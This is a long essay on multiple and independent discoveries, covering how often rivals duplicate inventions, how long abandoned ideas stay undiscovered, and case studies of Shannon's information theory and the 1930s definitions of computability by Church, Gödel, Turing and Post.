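Potter's rate for successes is nearly 2,000 times the rate from patent interferences. Some of the difference arises because Potter allowed rivals to be decades apart, while Hill and Stein's races had to overlap within months. Potter also used broader definitions, so he counted cases that a patent examiner would have rejected.

The most important difference, though, is probably what the researchers sampled. Most patents and papers are minor, and few people would have wanted to produce the same one. The inventions in Potter's sample solved problems that many people wanted to fix, such as corroding steel or explosions in mines. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* sets out this logic in a model where scientists choose what to work on and the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most entrants.

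They tested this by predicting how many citations a paper on each protein would receive. The predictions used only information available before the work began, such as how much others had already written about the protein and whether it occurs in humans. In Clancy's summary, proteins with higher predicted citations attracted many more teams, and the group of similar proteins with the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the median group. He also reports that papers on proteins with multiple discoverers received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the others. This is weaker evidence than the predictions, because a race might itself draw attention to a result.

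Suppose we change Price's model so that half of all possible discoveries attract 1.9 discoverers on average and the other half attract 0.1, which keeps the overall average at one. Then 67% of the discoveries people make in the popular half are multiples, compared with 5% in the neglected half. This gap resembles the one between Potter's inventions and ordinary research projects. The proportion of possible discoveries that nobody makes also rises, from 37% to 53%, because the extra discoverers in the popular half mostly duplicate one another's work, while nobody makes 90% of the discoveries in the neglected half.

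Contact between inventors also raises some of the rates. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied engineers from competing firms who were developing mobile phone standards. They compared records of who attended each standards meeting and what documents the firms received with later patents. Patents were more likely to be similar when their inventors had been exposed to the same information. Meeting in person had a stronger effect, raising the likelihood by a factor of up to about five. If one of those engineers had missed the meetings, a rival might never have had the matching idea, so counts of similar inventions can overstate how many would have appeared without a particular inventor.

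### From a yearly chance to a delay

The counterfactual delay depends on how likely someone else is to make the discovery in each year that it remains unmade. Clancy estimates this from the rate of multiples. Suppose a project takes one year, and there is a 2 to 3% chance that somebody else publishes the same result during that year. If the scientist abandons the project and the yearly chance, p, stays the same, the probability that nobody has made the discovery after n years is (1 − p)^n. After 20 years, this is 67% if p is 2% and 54% if p is 3%.

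| Yearly chance that someone else makes the discovery | Still missing after 20 years | Even odds that someone has made it after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | about 690 years |
| 0.8% | 85% | 86 years |
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 7 years |

Clancy roughly estimates that 0.8% of patents are reinvented each year. In a large sample of patents, examiners cited about 14% over the following decade as grounds for rejecting a later application. He estimates that at most 57% of those rejections were serious enough to defeat the application, which leaves about 8% of patents reinvented per decade. He puts little weight on this number. It omits people who found the earlier patent and gave up, and it includes people who knew about the earlier invention and tried to patent something too close to it.

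If someone else has a 2 to 3% chance each year of making a discovery that an ordinary research project abandoned, more than half of abandoned ideas would still be undiscovered after 20 years. That makes Merton's claim that all discoveries are in principle multiples hard to maintain on any human timescale. The wait could be even longer, because many projects take more than a year. If the 2 to 3% chance covers a two-year project, Clancy calculates that 74 to 82% of ideas would still be undiscovered after 20 years.

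These estimated waits may also be too long, because Hill and Stein's figure covers only the end of a project, while Hagstrom's covers a whole one. If a team faces a 3% chance that a rival finishes within a window of two to six months, that is equivalent to about 6 to 17% a year. At those rates, only 3 to 30% of structures would still be unsolved after 20 years. Protein structures may be unusual, since everybody in the field can see which ones remain unsolved. But the example shows how much the estimated delay depends on the period a rate covers, which is uncertain for many of the published rates.

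The assumption that the chance of discovery stays constant is also doubtful. A missing idea may become easier to see as a field fills in the surrounding knowledge, or it may become less likely to be found each year as researchers move on to other problems. Historians cannot tell from ordinary records which happens more often, because publication usually ends the search. Wars that cut scientists off from one another provide better evidence, because scientists on one side may keep searching after someone on the other has published.

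### Which discoveries are fragile

Clancy does not apply the low rates to major discoveries. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, half of such ideas will be discovered within seven years, and only 12% will still be missing after 20. He concludes that the main ideas in science and technology are robust but smaller contributions are not. Many people could discover the big ideas that people can see coming, but without its original authors, most individual papers could go unwritten for decades.

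He thinks the main danger is with ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. These ideas attract as few people as minor ones do, so if the one interested scientist gives up, the wait may be very long. The discovery can still change a field when somebody makes it. On this view, a discovery's fame is a poor guide to how inevitable it was, and one has to ask instead how important it looked beforehand to the people who might have worked on it.

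Potter's results count somewhat against this. His list includes both inventions that people wanted at the time, such as the miner's safety lamp, and discoveries whose importance emerged later, such as electrical induction (the production of a current by a changing magnetic field). The overall rate of multiples was high, and he would have expected a lower rate if discoveries of the second kind were much more fragile. He calls this weak evidence because he did not compare the two kinds directly.

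The missing comparison matters because the overall rate could hide a large difference between the two kinds of invention. If the list were split evenly between inventions people wanted and inventions whose value nobody foresaw, rates of 80% for the first kind and 30% for the second would produce the 55% that Potter found. He found no independent effort for about 85 of the inventions, and these could include most of the ones whose value nobody foresaw.

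Electrical induction also shows why the separation would be difficult. Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry discovered it independently around 1831, decades before it became the basis of an electrical industry. Physicists had known since 1820 that a current produces magnetism, and several were trying to get the reverse effect. They had a strong reason to look for induction even though they had no idea what it would be worth. Several people can therefore pursue the same discovery even if nobody foresees its importance, as long as it answers a question that people in the field are already asking.

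Another limitation of Potter's list, which no reclassification could remove, is that it contains only inventions that somebody eventually made. The most fragile ideas would be important ones that nobody has had yet, and they cannot appear in any count of discoveries.

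## Information theory in the 1940s

Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded information theory with a paper published in two parts in July and October 1948. Some writers treat it as the work of a lone genius and others as a multiple discovery, but they are mostly referring to different parts of the paper. It contains a formula for how fast information can travel over a noisy channel, and six other people published that formula or something close to it at about the same time. It also contains a general theory of communication, which includes the formula as a special case and whose central theorem, as far as historians know, nobody else had.

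### The capacity formula

The formula is C = W log₂(1 + P/N).

- C is the capacity of the channel, the highest rate in bits per second at which it can carry information almost without error. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities.
- W is the bandwidth, the width of the range of frequencies that the channel carries, in hertz (cycles per second).
- P is the average power of the signal when it reaches the receiver.
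- N is the average power of the noise. The formula assumes noise that adds to the signal, has the same strength at every frequency in the band and follows the Gaussian bell curve.
- log₂ is the logarithm to base 2. For example, log₂ 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise has a capacity of 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 29,900 bits per second. Doubling the bandwidth at the same power ratio would double the capacity, while doubling the signal power would add only about 3,000 bits per second, because it raises the logarithm by about 1.

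In the 1920s Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley related the speed of transmission to bandwidth and to the number of different signal values in use, but neither worked out that number from the noise. Lundheim (2002), in *On Shannon and “Shannon’s formula”*, asks why this step took another twenty years, since most of the people who took it used only mathematics that engineers already had in the 1920s. He gives much of the credit to two inventions of the 1930s. Edwin Armstrong showed that frequency modulation could reduce the noise in a radio signal by using a wider band. Alec Reeves invented pulse code modulation (PCM), which measures a signal at regular intervals, rounds each measurement to one of a fixed set of levels and transmits a code for that level.

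Both methods use extra bandwidth to overcome noise, so engineers wanted to know how much bandwidth would offset a given amount of noise. Shannon (1948) mentioned this trade-off in the first sentence of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. If Lundheim is right, several people found the formula at about the same time because they faced the same engineering problem, not because they followed the same intellectual fashion.

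### Tuller's argument

Five of the six other authors counted how many signal levels a receiver can tell apart. William Tuller, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did this in a thesis that he defended in June 1948 and published the next year as *Theoretical limitations on the rate of transmission of information* (1949). His argument has four steps:

1. A channel with a bandwidth of B hertz can carry 2B independent measurements of the signal, called samples, each second.
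2. Noise blurs every sample. Tuller assumed that a receiver cannot recognize a change in the signal smaller than the noise, but always recognizes a change equal to it.
3. If the strongest signal has amplitude s and the noise has amplitude n, the receiver can distinguish 1 + s/n levels.
4. A choice among m equally likely levels carries log₂ m bits, so the channel can carry 2B log₂(1 + s/n) bits per second.

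Tuller's formula uses amplitudes where Shannon's uses powers. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a power ratio of 1,000 corresponds to an amplitude ratio of about 31.6. On the same telephone line, each sample then has 32.6 possible levels and carries 5.03 bits, so 6,000 samples a second carry about 30,200 bits. This is within 1% of Shannon's figure. The two formulas give nearly the same result only when the signal is much stronger than the noise, though Lundheim says most readers would consider them equivalent.

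| Signal power ÷ noise power | Shannon's formula (bits per second) | Tuller's formula (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29,900 | 30,200 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 20,800 |
| 10 | 10,400 | 12,300 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 43 | 825 |

The rates in the right-hand column exceed the limit that Shannon's formula gives for Gaussian noise, so nobody can reliably achieve them. The excess hardly matters on a good telephone line, but it would badly mislead an engineer who had to receive a signal weaker than the noise.

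Rioul and Magossi (2014), in *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule*, found that a more careful count of levels gives Shannon's formula exactly. Suppose a transmitter uses four equally likely levels, −3, −1, 1 and 3 volts, and the noise is equally likely to add anything between −1 and 1 volt. The receiver can always tell which level the transmitter sent, so each sample carries 2 bits. The average signal power is 5 (the mean of 9, 1, 1 and 9) and the average noise power is 1/3, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 15. Shannon's formula gives ½ log₂(1 + 15) bits per sample, which is also 2. The match holds for any number of evenly spaced levels. Tuller's version doesn't match exactly because he used the typical sizes of the signal and the noise instead of their extremes.

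Textbooks often credit the level-counting rule to Hartley, which would date it to 1928. Rioul and Magossi point out that Hartley never compares signal with noise in his paper, and they trace the attribution to an influential 1965 textbook.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, took the approach closest to Shannon's in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). He treated the signal and the noise as random quantities and calculated how much someone learns about the signal by observing their sum. The answer is ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per sample, which agrees with Shannon's formula however weak the signal is. But Wiener did not base his definition of information on any particular communication problem, so he had no reason to ask whether a transmitter could send messages at that rate without errors.

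Shannon acknowledged in his paper that others had developed similar formulas independently, "although with somewhat different interpretations". Some of them mainly wanted a way to assess equipment. The French engineer André Clavier, in *Evaluation of transmission efficiency according to Hartley's expression of information content* (1948), used his version to rate existing pulse systems against an ideal one. C. W. Earp made a similar comparison among types of modulation in *Relationship between rate of transmission of information, frequency bandwidth and signal-to-noise ratio* (1948). By Patinkin's central-message test, neither man would be credited with discovering a fundamental limit on communication, though other engineers could have used their formulas as one.

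### How independent the derivations were

| Author | In print | Method | Known contact with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacques Laplume, France | April 1948 | Counting levels | None known |
| Stanford Goldman, MIT | May 1948 | Counting levels | Learned of the formula from Tuller |
| C. W. Earp | June 1948 | Counting levels | Knew of a 1947 meeting where Shannon and Clavier spoke, but dated his first draft to October 1946 |
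| William Tuller, MIT | June 1948 (thesis) | Counting levels | Knew from spring 1946 that Shannon was working on the subject |
| Claude Shannon, Bell Labs | July and October 1948 | Probability | Learned of Wiener's and Tuller's results after finishing his paper |
| Norbert Wiener, MIT | 1948 | Probability | Had taught Shannon, but had little contact with him in these years |
| André Clavier, France | December 1948 | Counting levels | Spoke at the same 1947 meeting as Shannon |

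Shannon also credited an H. Sullivan, but he gave no reference, so it is hard to say what Sullivan had found.

Tuller wrote that he heard of Shannon's work in the spring of 1946, when he had just completed the basic work behind his own paper, and that he learned the details only in the summer of 1948, about eight months after finishing everything he reported. A contemporary record partly supports his account, which is useful because people who claim independent discovery usually benefit from being believed. *Communications and Related Projects*, a progress report that MIT's electronics laboratory produced soon after October 1947, refers to results that Tuller had reported that July. It also credits a statistical definition of information to Wiener, Shannon "and others" before Shannon had published his, so news of the work was clearly spreading before publication.

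In late 1947, Shannon and Clavier presented their results at a meeting of the Institute of Radio Engineers in New York, but neither cited the other in print. Lundheim dates the meeting to December 12, but Rioul and Magossi quote a footnote by Earp that gives November 12. The November date is more likely to be right because Earp published the footnote only months after the meeting.

The list of seven authors overstates the number of independent discoveries. Goldman learned of the formula from Tuller, and both worked at MIT, as did Wiener. Clavier worked for a subsidiary of the telecommunications company ITT, and he and Earp both published in ITT's technical journal. But even if each institution counts only once, Bell Labs, MIT, ITT and Laplume's employer had all produced a version by the end of 1948. The counterfactual delay for the formula was therefore probably very short. Laplume's version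 was published three months before the first part of Shannon's paper.

Rioul and Magossi suggest the name "Tuller–Shannon formula" because 1946 is the earliest date they found for the formula. Pierce, Shannon's colleague at Bell Labs, reports in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973) that Shannon had been working toward the theory since 1940, but this does not establish when Shannon had the formula.

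### The sampling theorem

The first step of Tuller's argument relies on the sampling theorem, another multiple discovery. According to the theorem, a signal with no frequencies above W hertz can be completely reconstructed from 2W evenly spaced samples per second. This is possible because, without higher frequencies, the signal cannot change fast enough to vary unpredictably between samples.

Ferreira and Higgins (2011), in *The Establishment of Sampling as a Scientific Principle*, identify five main contributors between 1928 and 1949. Nyquist laid the foundations with his work on telegraph speed. By 1939, Herbert Raabe had built a system in Germany that sent several telephone calls over one line by sampling each in turn. He needed to know how often to sample, and he found that sampling a tone creates false tones at other frequencies. If the system samples a 3,000-hertz tone 5,000 times a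 second, the lowest false tone is at 2,000 hertz, where it mixes with the speech. At 8,000 samples a second, the lowest false tone is at 5,000 hertz, and a filter can remove it. In general, the false tones stay above the signal if the sampling rate is more than twice the signal's highest frequency.

Vladimir Kotelnikov in the Soviet Union (1933), Shannon (1949) and Isao Someya in Japan (1949) each gave the series that rebuilds a signal from its samples. Ferreira and Higgins find none of the three proofs strictly rigorous, but the results match. Mathematicians had already developed the necessary theory, in a tradition going back to Cauchy, and Shannon knew this. The engineers mainly discovered that it mattered for communication.

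News of the sampling theorem failed to spread after Kotelnikov published it, and others later introduced it virtually independently of him. Shannon and Someya did so sixteen years after his publication, in two other countries. Even if Shannon had left the theorem out of his work, engineers could have learned it from Someya that same year.

### What only Shannon had

Shannon's general theory separates the source of a message from the channel that carries it. He defined a source as anything that produces symbols with certain probabilities, whatever the symbols mean. Its information rate is its entropy, the average unpredictability of what it produces. If each symbol is chosen independently of the others, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible symbols, where p is the probability of each symbol. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads 90% of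 the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so a good code can record a long series of its tosses using less than half a binary digit per toss on average.

Like Shannon, Wiener defined information through probabilities and related it to entropy. According to the statistician I. J. Good, Alan Turing had introduced a measure similar to Shannon's into secret British codebreaking by 1940. Turing met Shannon during the war, but Shannon later said that they never talked about cryptography. At MIT, Robert Fano studied how to encode a source efficiently for a noiseless channel. In *The Transmission of Information* (1949), he conceded that Wiener and Shannon had already published most of his results. Fano's report came out after Shannon's paper and borrowed the word "bit" from it, so it is only weak evidence of independent discovery.

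Shannon defined a channel just as broadly, as anything that turns the symbols going in into symbols coming out, with certain probabilities of error. He then defined the capacity of any such channel as

C = max[H(x) − H_y(x)],

where H(x) is the receiver's uncertainty about the message before receiving anything, H_y(x) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and "max" means that the sender uses the channel in the best possible way. Suppose a channel carries 0s and 1s and flips 1% of them at random. At best, the receiver starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each digit and ends with 0.08, so the capacity is 0.92 bits per digit. For a channel with Gaussian noise and limited signal power, the same definition gives W log₂(1 + P/N).

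This definition is important because of the channel coding theorem. If a source produces information more slowly than the channel's capacity, some code will transmit it with as few errors as desired, but errors are unavoidable if the source is faster than that.

The first half of the theorem is surprising because the obvious way to reduce errors is repetition, which slows transmission. Sending each digit three times and taking the majority reduces the error rate in the example from 1% to 0.03% but cuts the speed to a third. Sending five copies reduces the error rate to 0.001% at a fifth of the speed. With repetition alone, an engineer could approach perfect accuracy only by reducing the speed toward zero. Shannon proved that codes exist that can send 0.9 bits of information per digit over this channel with as few errors as anyone likes.

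Shannon's proof was indirect. One version averages the error over all randomly chosen codes and shows that this average is tiny when the blocks of symbols are long enough. At least one code must be as good as the average, though the proof does not identify it. Pierce notes that near-perfect transmission also requires complicated encoding and a long delay. Lundheim considers the possibility of error-free communication the most astonishing part of Shannon's work, and says that Wiener did not even hint at it.

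### Why counting levels does not prove the theorem

Counting levels works only if the noise has a definite maximum. Rioul and Magossi show that the careful version gives a correct capacity formula for such a channel, and that the channel needs no code because the receiver never confuses two levels. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so in the example with four levels, Gaussian noise with the same average power would make the receiver misread about 6% of the samples, or about 375 a second on the 3,000-hertz line. Tuller's levels are so close together that a receiver choosing the nearest one would be wrong about 60% of the time. Moving the levels further apart reduces the errors but never eliminates them, and it leaves room for fewer levels.

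Shannon himself used level counting as a "crude estimate" in a 1949 paper. He wrote that a receiver can distinguish K√(1 + P/N) levels reasonably well, where K is a number close to 1 that depends on what "reasonably well" means. With this method, K has to be chosen by judgment. Showing that K can be 1 with almost no errors requires considering many samples together.

In *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, Shannon used geometry to find how fast a noisy channel can carry information. He represented a signal of n samples as a single point in a space of n dimensions. The noise in one sample is unpredictable, but its total energy over thousands of samples is almost constant, so noise of average power N moves the point by a nearly fixed distance, √(nN). The receiver can identify the signal if the possible signals are far enough apart that the balls of this radius around them barely overlap.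 If the signals have average power P, all the received points lie within a larger ball of radius √(n(P + N)). Comparing volumes shows that at most about (1 + P/N)^(n/2) small balls fit inside the large one. A channel of bandwidth W carries 2W independent samples per second, so the limit is W log₂(1 + P/N) bits per second, and signals chosen at random come close to it.

Tuller's formula therefore comes close to the right number, but he did not show that anyone could communicate at that rate. An engineer with only his argument would have known roughly what to expect from a good PCM system, but would have had no reason to look for codes that remove nearly all errors without giving up most of the speed.

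### Was Shannon's work a singleton?

Lundheim concludes that the formula was a concept "whose time had come", while the general theory was clearly ahead of its time. In a textbook that Rioul and Magossi quote, the information theorist Robert McEliece wrote that, in hindsight, physics was ripe for special relativity in 1905. He thought the same was not true of information theory, because even communication specialists could not at first see the significance of Shannon's results. In 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who advises others to study singletons, tentatively listed Shannon's theory among them. The closest earlier work he knew of, notably Nyquist's, was twenty years older and had none of the core ideas. He also listed special relativity, which McEliece thought physics had been ready for.

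The four questions for a claimed multiple give different answers for different parts of Shannon's work.

| Result | Same statement? | Equally general? | Equally well justified? | Independent and close in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, by counting levels | Nearly, for strong signals | Yes | No | Partly independent, within about two years |
| Formula, by Wiener | Yes | Yes | Not as a limit on error-free transmission | Largely independent, same year |
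| Sampling theorem | Yes | Yes, for Kotelnikov, Shannon and Someya | Yes, though no proof was fully rigorous | Independent, up to 16 years apart |
| Channel coding theorem | No second discoverer known | – | – | – |

Wentworth's claim of a twenty-year gap is wrong if it covers the formula or the entropy measure. When Weaver (1949) introduced the theory to readers of *Scientific American*, he called it "by no means a wholly new theory" and mentioned Wiener's contributions. The claim is much stronger for the coding theorem. The theorem could still be a forestalled multiple, but nobody has produced notebooks or drafts from a rival who was close to it.

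Other researchers' response to the paper also suggests that no rival was close. They took up the formula almost at once, and in 1949 the engineer Marcel Golay called it "now classical", but they were slower to take up the general theory. The mathematician Joseph Doob, reviewing Shannon's paper that year, complained that it was "not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". Pierce heard from competent people that Wiener never found out what Shannon had done because he thought he already knew. Pierce also recalls that much of the material at a 1950 London symposium on information theory had little to do with Shannon's ideas, and that mathematicians began to supply more satisfactory proofs only in 1953. People who were a year or two from proving the theorem would probably have recognized it faster.

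Engineers might have reached Shannon's theorem by another route. Richard Hamming devised error-correcting codes in the late 1940s because computing and switching machines made mistakes, and Pierce stresses that information theory did not lead Hamming to these codes. Shannon's paper cited one of them before Hamming had published it. Once engineers had codes that corrected errors with fewer extra symbols than repetition, somebody would probably have asked how few such codes could need. But it would have been much harder to guess that errors can practically disappear at any rate below a channel's fixed capacity, and harder still to prove it with codes that nobody knew how to build.

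## Computability in the 1930s

Unlike Shannon's coding theorem, which has no known second discoverer, the exact definition of calculation had several. Between about 1932 and 1936, logicians in three places asked what people can calculate by following fixed rules. Their answers used very different terms, but mathematicians proved that they picked out exactly the same functions. Many logicians regard this agreement as strong evidence that the definition is right, but Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, was fully convinced only by an argument from Alan Turing, a young mathematician in Cambridge.

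### Hilbert's decision problem

Mathematicians have used step-by-step methods since antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for what logicians call an effective method:

- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
- Anyone who follows them without error gets the result in a finite number of steps.
- A person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil.
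- It demands no insight or ingenuity from that person.

The last condition is vague, but this didn't matter when mathematicians only wanted to show that a method existed, because they could produce it. To show that no method exists, they had to rule out every possible one, including those nobody had thought of.

In 1928 the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the decision problem the main problem of mathematical logic. The problem was to find an effective method for telling whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", and it can express a great deal of mathematics. Hilbert's group already had methods for simpler kinds of logic, and he expected a general one to follow. John von Neumann and the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy doubted that a general method existed, but neither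 had a proof.

### Addition in three systems

Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, devised the lambda calculus as part of a new foundation for logic. It is a notation for functions in which the basic operation is substitution. The expression λx[...] stands for the function that turns x into whatever the brackets contain. The system has no numbers to begin with, so Church represented each number as an instruction to apply some function f that many times:

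- 1 is λfx.f(x)
- 2 is λfx.f(f(x))
- 3 is λfx.f(f(f(x)))

The successor function S = λnfx.f(n(f, x)) adds one by applying f once more. Addition is λmn.n(S, m), which starts with m and adds one n times. For example, 2 + 3 becomes S(S(S(2))), and further substitution turns this into the expression for 5. A function is lambda-definable if some expression produces all its values in this way.

Gödel's recursive functions look more like ordinary mathematics. Two equations define addition:

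- m + 0 = m
- m + S(n) = S(m + n)

Mathematicians had long defined functions by primitive recursion, in which each value depends on the one before. To find 2 + 2 this way, we rewrite it as S(2 + 1), where S(n) is the number after n, then as S(S(2 + 0)), then as S(S(2)), which is 4. In 1934 Gödel adapted a suggestion from the French logician Jacques Herbrand and allowed much more general sets of equations. He required only that simple rules of substitution and replacement yield exactly one value for each input. Functions defined this way are called general recursive.

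Turing imagined a machine that moves along a tape divided into squares and reads one square at a time. It has a finite number of internal states, and a table tells it what to do for each combination of state and symbol. To add two numbers, we can write them as groups of strokes with one blank square between them and start the machine on the leftmost stroke, in state A:

| State | If the square has a stroke | If the square is blank |
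|---|---|---|
| A | Move right, stay in A | Write a stroke, change to B |
| B | Move right, stay in B | Move left, change to C |
| C | Erase the stroke and stop | – |

To add 3 and 2, the machine fills the gap between three strokes and two strokes, making six in a row, then erases the last one. Turing's own machines mostly ran forever, printing the digits of a number. Stephen Kleene, a former student of Church's, later adapted them to compute functions of whole numbers.

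Emil Post, a logician in New York, described a nearly identical system in 1936. *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints his paper alongside part of Turing's. Post's "worker" moves along an endless row of boxes, each empty or marked. The worker follows a numbered list of directions, which can say to mark a box, erase a mark, move left or right, or check whether the box is marked. The numbers serve the same purpose as Turing's states. The adding machine above translates into eight directions, beginning with "if the box is marked, go to direction 2; if not, go to direction 3".

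### Why the decision problem has no solution

An exact definition let Church and Turing prove that some problems have no method of solution. A textbook version of the argument for Turing's machines has four steps:

1. Suppose some machine could tell, from any machine's table, whether that machine would ever stop if it received its own table as input.
2. Use it to build a contrary machine, which stops if the answer is "never stops" and runs forever if the answer is "stops".
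3. Give the contrary machine its own table. It stops only if it does not stop, which is impossible, so the machine in step 1 cannot exist.
4. For any machine and input, we can write a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when the machine stops. A machine that solved Hilbert's problem could therefore do the impossible job in step 1.

Turing's original argument was about whether a machine would ever print a particular symbol. Church showed in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (1936) that no recursive function can determine whether repeated substitution in a lambda expression ever ends. He extended the result to Hilbert and Ackermann's logic in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936).

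These proofs show that no Turing machine or recursive function can solve Hilbert's problem. The conclusion that no effective method can solve it also depends on what is now called the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can calculate by following fixed rules.

### Who knew of whom

| Date | Event | Contact with the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–21 | Post obtains his first results, which he does not publish | None; the others had not begun |
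| 1932–33 | Church and Kleene develop lambda-definability | Had studied Gödel's 1931 paper |
| Spring 1934 | Gödel lectures on general recursive functions at Princeton | Knew of Church's proposal |
| April 1935 | Church publicly identifies calculable functions with recursive ones | Knew Gödel's definition from his lectures |
| Spring 1936 | Church publishes his results on unsolvable problems | As above |
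| April–May 1936 | Turing shows his draft to Max Newman, then submits it | Learned of the Princeton work when the paper was almost ready |
| October 1936 | Post submits his model | Knew Church's work but not Turing's |
| November–December 1936 | Turing's paper appears in two parts | – |

The Princeton definitions came from one group. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, recalls that von Neumann gave a talk there in the fall of 1931 about Gödel's proof that systems of arithmetic contain statements they can neither prove nor disprove. Church added the subject to his course, and Kleene read Gödel's paper at once. Zach, in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, traces much of the later work to that paper, including the technique of representing formulas as numbers. Gödel came to Princeton in 1933, and Church and Kleene attended his lectures the next spring.

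Turing came to the decision problem through a 1935 course by Newman, a topologist at Cambridge. Newman later remembered describing a constructive process as purely mechanical, and perhaps saying that a machine could do it. Turing worked on the problem from the summer of 1935 to the spring of 1936, according to *1936* (Hoare, 2004). The London Mathematical Society hesitated to publish his paper because Church had already submitted similar work, but according to *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability* (Soare, 2008), Newman persuaded the society that Turing's approach was different enough from Church's. Turing went to Princeton to study under Church only after he had finished the main work.

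An editor's note on Post's paper states that he wrote it entirely independently of Turing's. But Post cited Church and expected his own model to prove equivalent to recursive functions. He therefore already knew that a definition was possible and had one to compare with his.

Post's earlier work is better evidence of independence. As a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton in 1920–21, he studied systems that turn strings of symbols into other strings. He showed that a very wide class of them reduces to systems with one starting string and a single kind of rule, which deletes certain symbols from the front of a string and adds others to the end. For example, a rule that replaces an initial "ab" with a final "c" turns "abba" into "bac". Post came to believe that such systems could generate anything finite rules can generate. On that assumption, he concluded that their decision problem had no solution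 and that a complete symbolic logic was impossible, about ten years before Gödel and fifteen before Church.

Hoare gives several reasons why Post did not publish. American mathematicians had little interest in logic, Post thought the work incomplete, and at the end of 1921 he had the first of many attacks of manic depression. He taught mostly in high schools until 1935. When he submitted an account in 1941, the *American Journal of Mathematics* rejected it. The editor, Hermann Weyl, told him in consolation that most leading American logicians knew in a general way what he had done. The account appeared in 1965, eleven years after Post's death.

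This largely retrospective account suggests that one person could reach much of the theory in 1921, but nobody else could build on the work because it was published late. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Post also seems not to have extended his argument to the decision problem for first-order logic, the case Hilbert cared about.

### How the definitions turned out to agree

To prove that two definitions pick out the same functions, a mathematician shows that each system can imitate the other. Kleene began by testing how much the lambda calculus could do. Addition was easy, but the predecessor function, which subtracts one, was so difficult that Church had almost convinced himself it was impossible. Kleene found the answer in a dentist's office in early 1932. He started with the three numbers (1, 1, 1) and repeatedly dropped the first, moved the others left and added a number one larger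 than the last:

(1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5), ...

After n steps, the first number is the predecessor of n. (Church's numbers began at 1, so Kleene let the predecessor of 1 be 1.) The lambda calculus can represent such triples and repeat an operation n times, so it can calculate predecessors. Kleene then found lambda definitions for every calculable function he tried, including those that require a search for the smallest number with some property.

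The reverse direction relies on Gödel's idea of coding. A list of numbers can be packed into one number by using them as powers of successive primes. The list 3, 1, 2 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5², or 600, and factoring 600 recovers the list. An entire calculation, with all its intermediate steps, can become a single number in the same way. Kleene used this to show that every general recursive function can take the form

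φ(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y)).

Here e is the code for the instructions and x is the input. T checks whether y is the code for a complete calculation that follows those instructions on that input. The symbol μy means "the smallest y that passes the check", and U reads the answer from it. T and U are both primitive recursive, so the search for y is the only part with no limit set in advance.

Kleene had already shown that the lambda calculus could compute everything in this formula, so every general recursive function is lambda-definable. The same coding works for lambda expressions and Turing machines, because both calculate in simple steps that can be checked by arithmetic. Church and Kleene published proofs that the two Princeton definitions are equivalent. In his 1936 paper, Turing added an outline of a proof that his machines compute the same functions as the lambda calculus, and he gave the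 details in 1937.

### The argument from confluence

Church cited the agreement between lambda-definability and recursiveness as a reason to accept his thesis. Kleene strengthened the argument in 1952 with Turing's machines and Post's later systems. The logician Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, named it the "argument by confluence" in his 1988 paper "The Confluence of Ideas in 1936". It can be set out as follows:

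1. Several researchers tried independently to define what people can calculate by fixed rules.
2. Their definitions pick out exactly the same functions.
3. Independent attempts that agree have probably found a real concept, and the likeliest one is the concept they were all trying to define.

The agreement is a theorem, so any weakness must lie in the researchers' independence or in the conclusion drawn from the agreement.

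There were fewer independent attempts than definitions. Lambda-definability and general recursiveness came from people who attended each other's lectures. Later definitions, such as Andrei Markov's algorithms of 1951, are weaker evidence than they seem, because by then everybody knew which functions a successful definition had to include. The best evidence is the agreement among the Princeton definitions, Turing's machines and the string systems Post began studying in 1920. A team that keeps its definition secret cannot get this kind of check from outsiders.

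The Princeton agreement still has some value as evidence. Church had designed the lambda calculus as part of a foundation for mathematics, not to capture calculation, and Kleene and Barkley Rosser proved the full system inconsistent. Gödel was not trying to support Church, whose proposal he had just rejected.

Researchers who never met can make the same error if they have the same training. The logician Georg Kreisel asked in 1965 what ruled out "the case of a systematic error". Turing and the Princeton group all knew Hilbert's program and Gödel's 1931 paper. Post started earlier, but he took his problems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell that had shaped the whole field.

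Elliott Mendelson raised a related but milder objection, that all the definitions might describe something close to calculability but not identical to it. Proving them equivalent shows only that they are either all right or all wrong.

The definitions of computability could be wrong only by leaving out functions that people can calculate. They do not include anything that people cannot calculate in principle, because a person with enough time and paper can carry out the instructions in any Turing machine's table. If the definitions do leave something out, then the lambda calculus, Gödel's equations and Turing's machines all leave out exactly the same functions. This would be a remarkable coincidence unless their inventors shared a mistaken assumption about which steps a calculation may contain.

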